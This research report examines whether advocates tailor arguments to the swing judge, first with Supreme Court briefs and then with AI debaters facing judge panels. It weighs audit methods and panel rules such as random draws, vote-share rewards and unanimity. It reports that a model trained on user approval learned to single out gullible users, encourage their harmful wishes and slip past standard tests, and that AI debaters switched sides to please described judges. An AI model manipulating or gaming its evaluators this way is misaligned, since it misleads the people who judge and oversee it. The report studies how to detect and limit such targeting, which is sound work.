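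| Thomas | 307 | Yes |
| Alito | 251 | Yes |
| Kennedy | 243 | No |
| Kagan | 225 | Yes |
| Rehnquist | 224 | No |
| Ginsburg | 207 | No |

Four of the eight justices had died or retired, so the lawyers who cited them were not seeking their votes. Feldman concludes that lawyers mostly cite whoever wrote the governing opinion in the relevant area of law. A recently appointed justice has few opinions to cite, even if that justice's vote is decisive.

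The government's lawyers cited Antonin Scalia most, on 80 pages, compared with about 60 for Roberts. Feldman reads this as an attempt to defend federal power in the language that the Court's conservative majority prefers. If so, the lawyers were adapting to the whole majority rather than to one justice. To show that lawyers target the median justice, a researcher would have to check whether they cite a justice more often, relative to the number of relevant opinions that justice has written, once the justice becomes the likely median.

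Feldman (2026), in *Were Briefs in the Supreme Court Tariff Case Written with Specific Justices in Mind?*, divides 44 briefs from the litigation over President Trump's tariffs into segments and measures how closely each segment's vocabulary resembles that of each justice. Feldman then compares the results with the pattern expected if lawyers aimed at the justices nearest the middle. This method can detect resemblance but not intention, because a brief about the limits of presidential power will sound like the justices who write most about that subject, whoever its author hoped to persuade. Feldman does not claim that targeting changes votes.

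No study appears to isolate how addressing the expected swing justice affects who wins. The nearest evidence is that lawyers who once clerked for a justice win that justice's vote more often than comparable lawyers do, which suggests that knowing a judge personally can help. But former clerks also do better with the other justices, so some of their advantage is probably general skill. The justice they clerked for also may not be the swing justice.

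### Predicting a justice's questions with AI

The best-known example of a lawyer using AI to study individual justices also comes from the tariff litigation. Neal Katyal argued against the tariffs in November 2025 and won. According to ABA Journal's *Neal Katyal draws criticism over TED Talk revealing AI use*, he later said he had prepared with a custom system trained on 25 years of the justices' questions and opinions. Harvey, the legal AI company that built the system, confirms that his team used it.

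Law360's *Shhh, What AI?* reports Katyal's claim that the system predicted Neil Gorsuch's question about the power to tax, Brett Kavanaugh's about the difference between tariffs and embargoes, and Amy Coney Barrett's concern about refunds. In Bloomberg Government's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback*, he also credits it with finding an "escape route" that would bring Roberts to his side. That would be tailoring an argument to one justice's vote, but the only evidence for it is Katyal's own account.

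The law professor John Greil notes that the talk never showed the system's full output (Greil 2026). Without it, nobody can tell how many predictions failed. A system that suggests hundreds of questions will get some right, and any lawyer who knew the case would think of many of them. The victory also does not show that the predictions helped.

In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested such systems more carefully. They gave language models the facts of a case and the transcript of the argument so far, and asked what a particular justice would say next. Human evaluators, including law students, often found the simulated questions as convincing as the real ones. *Facts & Fictions* (2026), a post about the research, reports that most models broadly covered more than 60% of the legal issues the justices had raised, but that the best model covered at most 41% on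 finer details.

A model that covers an issue hasn't necessarily predicted which justice would raise it. A stricter test would measure whether a simulated Barrett predicts Barrett's questions better than a simulated Gorsuch does. The study also measured questions rather than votes, and a justice may ask the hardest questions of the side he or she intends to support.

The simulated justices were also too agreeable. When a lawyer switched to the opponent's side mid-argument, the models objected less than 10% of the time. A debater that practised against judges like these could learn habits that a real panel would punish.

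### Why court records cannot settle the question

Even if briefs addressed to the median justice won more often, the targeting might not be the cause. Experienced lawyers are more likely to study the justices closely, but they also write better briefs and can choose stronger cases. The Solicitor General's influence on the swing justice is similarly hard to isolate, because the government often decides which disputes to enter.

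The opposite finding would be just as hard to interpret. In a close case, both sides may write for the justice in the middle, and their efforts could offset each other as two debaters' do. Studying only 5–4 decisions adds to the difficulty because it can exclude briefs that succeeded. For example, a brief that won over two wavering justices may have turned a 4–5 defeat into a 6–3 victory.

The federal courts of appeals would allow a better test. They usually hear cases in panels of three, typically drawn at random, and in many of these courts lawyers write their briefs before learning who will sit. A researcher could check whether lawyers shift their oral arguments towards the concerns of the panel's median judge once they know the names. Because the lawyers didn't choose the panel, the researcher could also compare how lawyers of similar skill fare when they learn the names early or late.

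## How large the gain is on a judge panel, and how panel rules change it

A calculation can show how much a debater could gain by addressing the median judge, although court records can't show how much a lawyer gains by doing so. The calculations in this section are original unless the text names a source. Most of them use the balanced panel from earlier, whose three judges vote for the debater with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The pivot probability is 0.82 for the middle judge and 0.5 for each of the others.

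### From opinions to verdicts

Suppose an argument raises the middle judge's probability of voting for the debater by two percentage points and doesn't affect the other judges. The debater's chance of winning rises by 0.82 × 2, or about 1.6 points, from 50% to 51.6%.

Some measured effects of persuasion are smaller than two points and others are larger. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares campaign advertisements with conversations with language models. The advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 points in Coppock and colleagues' experiments, while the conversations moved people towards the model's position by an average of 3.5 points. The models had this effect when the researchers explicitly told them to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only supplied information.

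The table treats each measured effect as a shift in the middle judge's vote. Its last column shows how many debates a developer would need to detect the result. The next part explains this column.

| Source of the shift | Shift in the middle judge (points) | Rise in the chance of winning (points) | Debates needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One presidential campaign advertisement | 0.7 | 0.6 | 119,000 |
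| Illustrative shift | 2.0 | 1.6 | 14,600 |
| Campaign contact before a referendum | 3.2 | 2.6 | 5,700 |
| Conversation with a language model | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4,800 |
| Typical conversation in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 9.4 | 7.7 | 650 |

The last row is the least certain, because that study measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and a person can move nine points without changing their vote.

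These figures are also averages over people whose views are more or less settled. The 3.5-point effect corresponds to a 48% increase in the odds of siding with the model. Someone at even odds would move by nearly 10 points, but someone at 90% or 10% would move by only three or four. The small average suggests that most people in the study already leaned clearly one way. If so, an undecided judge could move much further than the average, and the debater's chance of winning would rise by about eight points instead of three. This assumes that undecided people respond as p(1 − p) predicts, which surveys of voters only partly support.

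The pivot probability of 0.82 is also high, because it comes from a panel that splits neatly into opposing sides. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) measured how often one vote decides the verdict on a real panel of AI judges. Seven language models from seven providers judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct, and 98 of the verdicts were 4–3. Any of the four judges in such a majority could have reversed the verdict, so the average judge was pivotal in about 9% of verdicts. At that rate, a two-point shift in one judge would raise the chance of winning by only 0.2 points.

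Questions about code have right answers, so those judges probably agreed more often than a panel chosen for opposing values would. But the majority was right on 65.3% of the close cases, compared with 85.5% of the rest, so a debater that can tip close votes on factual questions would be influencing the cases where the panel is already least reliable.

Targeting the swing judge gains almost nothing on a panel of copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges built from the same Qwen3 model on one set of questions. If three evenly undecided judges were that correlated, each would be pivotal less than 3% of the time. Calculations that treated the votes as independent misjudged the accuracy of such juries by a median of eight or nine percentage points, while correcting for correlation reduced the error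 to less than one point. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independence would predict. The estimates below therefore apply best to people, or to AI judges with truly different leanings.

### What an audit can detect and what training can learn

A developer who suspected targeting could test for it by running two versions of the debater against the same opponent, one that targets the middle judge and one that doesn't. Suppose the targeting version's true win rate is 51.6% and the other's is 50%. The developer would need about 14,600 debates with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference.

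With three human judges per debate, that comes to nearly 88,000 judgments. Carro and colleagues' entire study of human judges used 507.

A better audit would count the middle judge's votes instead of the panel's verdicts. This would reduce the number of debates needed to about 9,800 per version, because the other judges' votes would no longer obscure the effect. Asking that judge for a probability before and after each debate would reduce the number further, to about 1,600 per version if the change in probability had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

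The same random noise affects training, but training can work without first establishing that a difference is real. After 1,000 debates with each version, the one that targets the middle judge would be ahead about 77% of the time. That lead would be weak evidence for an auditor, but a training method that reinforces whatever has won so far would usually shift toward targeting the middle judge, and it could keep correcting errors over many thousands of debates.

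Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn to target certain users even when they are rare. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and the researchers made some of them gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still treating most other users properly.

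The experiment shows that a model can learn whom to target without anyone labelling the targets. The reward for exploiting each of those users was large, though, so it doesn't show that training would find an advantage as small as 1.6 points. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity often missed the change in the model's behaviour. A developer might likewise miss targeting by testing the debater's arguments on an average reader.

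### When a narrow argument beats a generic one

So far, we have assumed that targeting one judge doesn't make the debater less persuasive to the others. Usually it does, because space is limited. Suppose a generic argument raises each judge's log-odds of voting for the debater by 0.4, which is close to the 48% increase in odds described above. The friendly judge's chance of voting for the debater rises from 90% to 93%, the undecided judge's from 50% to 60%, and the hostile judge's from 10% to 14%. The debater's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 61.6%.

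An argument that moves only the middle judge must push that judge by about 0.58 to do as well as the generic argument, which is 46% more than the generic argument pushes them. The threshold is this low because most of the generic argument's benefit also comes from the middle judge.

Few tailored messages have exceeded that threshold in experiments. Tappin and colleagues' advertisements did, with an advantage of about 70%. The advantage was only about 5% in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, and neither Argyle and colleagues nor Hackenburg and Margetts found a clear advantage.

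To reach the threshold, tailoring would have to raise the middle judge's odds 20% above what the generic argument achieves. Salvi and colleagues estimated a 49% increase in their live debates, which is well above 20% but too uncertain to show whether tailoring reaches the threshold.

The 46% threshold is too pessimistic because it assumes that an argument written for one judge has no effect on the others. Hackenburg and Margetts' messages written for the wrong kind of reader still raised support by 3.1 percentage points, half as much as the generic ones. If a narrow argument likewise has half the effect of a generic one on the outer judges, it needs to be only 23% stronger for the middle judge.

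| Extra push on the middle judge from tailoring | Chance of winning if the others don't move | Chance of winning if the others move half as far |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.5% | 60.3% |
| 70% | 63.4% | 65.2% |

The generic argument wins 61.6% of the time. Tailoring the argument to the middle judge lowers that win rate by one to three percentage points if the advantage is 5%, and raises it by two to four if the advantage is 70%. A debater with enough space could make the generic case in full and add a passage for the middle judge. Tailoring would then always help, but an advantage of 5% would raise the win rate by only 0.4 points.

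### Which lessons from campaigns carry over

Most differences between a campaign and a debate raise or lower the persuasiveness of generic and targeted arguments together. A few also change which kind works better.

Judges' attention to the arguments raises the estimated gain. David Rand, who has studied persuasion by chatbots, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade people only if they engage with it, and that this is a high bar. Campaigns spend much of their money trying to get voters to engage, whereas judges read the arguments because that is their job.

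Judges also read more argument than people in campaign experiments do, a few hundred words from each side, which raises the estimate above what those experiments suggest. But most judges only read, and the largest effects of AI persuasion come from conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, talking with a model was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it in one comparison and 52% more persuasive in another. A judge who only reads should therefore move less than the people in those conversations, though the difference would shrink if judges could question the debaters.

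Immediate verdicts raise the estimate as well, because the panel votes before any of the effect fades.

The estimated gain is smaller when the opponent responds, through both rebuttal and imitation, and this probably reduces it more than anything else here. If a debater's tailored argument is 70% stronger for the middle judge and half as strong for the others, the debater wins about 54% of debates against an opponent that makes a generic argument of ordinary strength, but 50% against one that has learned to tailor its argument in the same way.

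The estimated gain is higher when a debater faces the same judges repeatedly. This favours targeting in particular, because repeated feedback let Williams and colleagues' model find its vulnerable users. But judges who see the same debater many times may learn to discount its habits, though less easily on questions of value.

A debater more skilled than human campaigners has a larger total effect but may gain less from targeting. In their comparison of AI systems with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each of 275 people was, and none exceeded the AI average. The AI systems' lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, although people at the 75th had less room to move. Of the people who began opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking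 with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

A debater that can convert hostile judges has less reason to concentrate on the undecided one. If the hostile judge responded twice as strongly as p(1 − p) predicts, a narrow argument with a small effect would need to be 66% stronger than a generic one to match it, instead of 44%. Even if the hostile judge responds only as predicted, a narrow argument needs a larger advantage when arguments are stronger, because the middle judge is soon convinced and further effort on that judge achieves little. When the generic argument pushes every judge by a full unit, the narrow one must be 57% stronger to match it.

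### Drawing the judges at random

A developer can also reduce the gain from targeting by changing the panel's rules. The table shows, for four rules, how much the debater gains from a small push on each judge and how strongly an argument must push the middle judge alone to match a generic push of 0.4 on every judge. The vote-share row gives gains in expected share of the votes, and the other rows give gains in the chance of winning, so gains are best compared within a row.

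| Rule | Friendly judge (0.9) | Middle judge (0.5) | Hostile judge (0.1) | Push on the middle judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, same three judges | 0.045 | 0.205 | 0.045 | 0.58 |
| Majority, three drawn from nine | 0.047 | 0.134 | 0.047 | 0.71 |
| Reward for vote share | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.030 | 0.72 |
| Unanimity | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 2.00 |

For the second rule, suppose the developer recruits three friendly, three undecided and three opposed judges, and draws three of the nine after the debaters have submitted their arguments. The debater no longer knows whether the panel will have one judge of each type. It might have two friendly judges and an undecided one, whose vote would usually make no difference.

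This nearly equalises the pivot probabilities, since a drawn judge now decides the verdict with probability 0.534 if undecided and 0.523 if friendly or hostile. The advantage of pushing an undecided judge falls from 4.6 times to 2.8 times. A narrow argument must now be 76% stronger than a generic one, so even an advantage as large as Tappin and colleagues' would not be enough if the argument had no effect on the other types of judge.

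There is also a 24% chance that the panel contains no undecided judge. An argument written for an undecided judge would then reach only people it doesn't suit. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* suggests that readers find such a message less relevant than a neutral appeal when they can tell it was meant for someone else.

The drawback is that more verdicts depend on luck. In 19 of the 84 possible draws, at least two of the three judges are friendly to the debater, and in another 19 at least two are hostile, so the draw mostly settles nearly half of all debates. This noise averages out over a long training run, though it slows learning. It matters more if the developer wants to act on a single verdict.

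Figure skating tried something similar after a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. The International Skating Union began to discard some judges' scores at random. Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* describes the version in which a computer selected nine of 12 judges. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, cites the statistician John Emerson's finding that the silver and bronze medallists in the pairs event at the 2006 World Championships would have swapped places if every judge's score had counted.

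A developer could avoid the chance involved in drawing a panel by having all nine judges vote. The undecided judges' advantage would then be a factor of 3.2, not much more than with a random panel, but each debate would take three times as much judge time. Drawing the panel late has another drawback, since judges who don't yet know they will serve cannot question the debaters.

### Rewarding votes instead of verdicts

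The developer could keep the same three judges and reward the debater for its share of the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did with repeated verdicts from one model. Every vote then adds the same amount to the reward, whether or not it decides the outcome. The middle judge's advantage again falls to 2.8 times, and a narrow argument must be 79% stronger than a generic one.

Under this vote-share rule, though, a debater can earn some reward even when it loses. If it wins one judge's vote by exploiting a personal weakness and persuades no one else, it still gets a third of the reward, whereas a majority rule would give it none. Rewarding vote share therefore shifts the incentive from targeting the middle judge toward hacking whichever judge is easiest to fool.

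Designers of AI evaluations often use a median or majority so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot determine the result. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice from language models, takes the median of three AI judges' scores for this reason. If two judges accept a claim and the third rejects it, the median is "accept", while the mean is an intermediate score that no judge gave.

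Zitzewitz describes the same trade-off in skating. Until 2002, a skater whom five of nine judges ranked first won the event, even if the other four ranked that skater last. This protected the result from a biased minority, but it may have encouraged deals among a majority. The sport then adopted a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. On a panel of nine, this is a compromise between majority rule and averaging every score. On a panel of three, it leaves only the middle score, so a developer who used it to protect against outliers would restore the incentive to target the median judge.

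### Requiring unanimity

If the debater needs all three votes, its best target is the judge least inclined to agree. On the balanced panel, the hostile judge is pivotal whenever the other two vote for the debater, which happens 45% of the time. The middle judge is pivotal only 9% of the time, because the hostile judge seldom agrees. A small push on the hostile judge raises the debater's chance of winning 1.8 times as much as the same push on the middle judge and nine times as much as on the friendly one.

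This rule has some appeal for value questions. The debater has to address the strongest objection on the panel, so the carer or the shopkeeper can't be outvoted and ignored. The rule also fits Alonso and Câmara's argument that a higher threshold forces a sender to supply better evidence. But it leads the debater to focus mostly on one extreme member, who may hold an unusual view or simply be stubborn, rather than on the whole panel.

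The larger problem is that most debates would have no winner. Each debater has a 4.5% chance of persuading all three judges, so 91% of debates end without agreement. If neither side earns anything from a deadlock, most debates provide little training signal. The debaters would also have different targets, since each would focus on the judge most hostile to it. Both would want to avoid deadlock, a shared interest that a zero-sum game is supposed to exclude. If a deadlock counts as a win for one side, that side needs only one vote, and the developer has to justify that advantage.

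Making the judges talk until they agree would produce more verdicts, but possibly less accurate ones. Carro and colleagues' panels of three AI judges were right 44.0% of the time when forced to reach consensus, compared with 53.8% with a simple vote.

### Why undecided judges still matter more

Under both random panels and vote-share rewards, the middle judge keeps an advantage of about 2.8 times. Every vote is equally likely to matter under these rules, so the advantage comes only from an undecided judge responding more to the same argument. The ratio is calculated from p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a judge at 50% and 0.09 for a judge at 90% or 10%.

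A voting rule affects how likely each judge's vote is to decide the outcome, but not how the judge reacts to what they read. Under unanimity, a debater's gain from targeting a judge is still the probability that the judge's vote is pivotal multiplied by the judge's responsiveness. The hostile judge is less responsive, but their vote is so much more likely to be pivotal that targeting them produces the larger gain.

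In principle, a developer could offset the middle judge's greater responsiveness by giving more weight to the votes of settled judges. Under a vote-share reward, each outer judge's vote would have to count 2.8 times as much as the middle judge's to make all three equally attractive targets. The most committed judges would then have the most influence over the verdict, and the developer would need to know beforehand who they were. Weighting votes by stated confidence would partly do this, though Carro and colleagues used it to improve accuracy.

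Removing the difference entirely may not be desirable. Debate is meant to help people who are unsure, and a debater would have little reason to inform them if it never gained more from doing so than from addressing people who had already decided. The 2.8 figure also depends on undecided judges being the easiest to persuade, and not all of them are.

### Hiding who the judges are

The easiest precaution for a developer is to withhold descriptions of the judges from the debating models, since the models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* often switched sides to suit the judge described to them.

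Some American appeals courts withhold the judges' names from lawyers. The Fourth Circuit's *Oral Argument Calendar* states that the court does not disclose which judges will hear a case until the morning of the argument. In Maryland Appellate Blog's *Reflecting on Secrecy in 4th Circuit Panel Composition* (2013), a lawyer on the way to one such hearing explained that lawyers who knew the names might prepare "unseemly (and often misguided)" pitches for particular judges' votes. Most federal appeals courts give more notice. Carlton Fields' *Prepping for the Panel (Or Not)* lists periods ranging from about a week in several circuits to 18 days in the Third.

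Keeping the panel secret can hurt judges as well as lawyers. Carlton Fields, a law firm, notes that a lawyer who knows the panel can study a relevant case that one of its members helped decide. The Race to the Bottom's *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals* argues that secrecy can therefore deprive judges of information they need. An AI debater that doesn't know a judge cares for a disabled parent may likewise never mention exemptions, which that judge would consider the most important part of the debate. The blog suggests a compromise in which the court names the panel after the lawyers have written their briefs but before oral argument. In an AI debate, the debaters could submit their main cases first and learn who the judges are only in time to answer their questions.

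Hiding the judges' names also doesn't stop a debater from learning about the pool they come from. The Maryland lawyer suspected that secrecy favours people who appear before the court regularly, and a debater in training appears more regularly than any lawyer. In the pool of nine described above, only a third of the judges are undecided, but the median judge is one of them on 55% of random panels of three and 76% of random panels of five. A larger panel is a more representative sample of the pool, so its median is easier to predict. A debater can therefore still do well without knowing any names by addressing the pool's typical median.

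To prevent this, the developer would have to change the pool itself from time to time by recruiting new judges with different views, which makes verdicts from different periods harder to compare. The debater may also pick up clues during a debate. For example, a judge who asks two questions about delivery vans has revealed a concern. A developer could stop judges from asking questions, but then judges couldn't get points clarified.

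Panel rules can also make judges harder to check. When the International Skating Union began discarding scores at random, it also stopped revealing which judge had given which score. It hoped this would let judges break corrupt agreements without being caught. Zitzewitz compared 16 events before the change with 23 soon after it, and found that the benefit to skaters of having a judge from their own country on the panel rose by about 20%. The increase was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of the improvement the union wanted.

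Skating officials were worried about deals between judges, so this result is weak evidence about whether anonymity prevents targeting. It does show that secrecy can make bias harder to investigate without reducing it. In Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, Zitzewitz recommends publishing each judge's scores again, and Emerson proposes an external review board. In an AI debate, the debaters and the auditors are different audiences, so a developer can withhold names and individual votes from the debaters while giving auditors the full record, including each judge's opinion before and after the debate.
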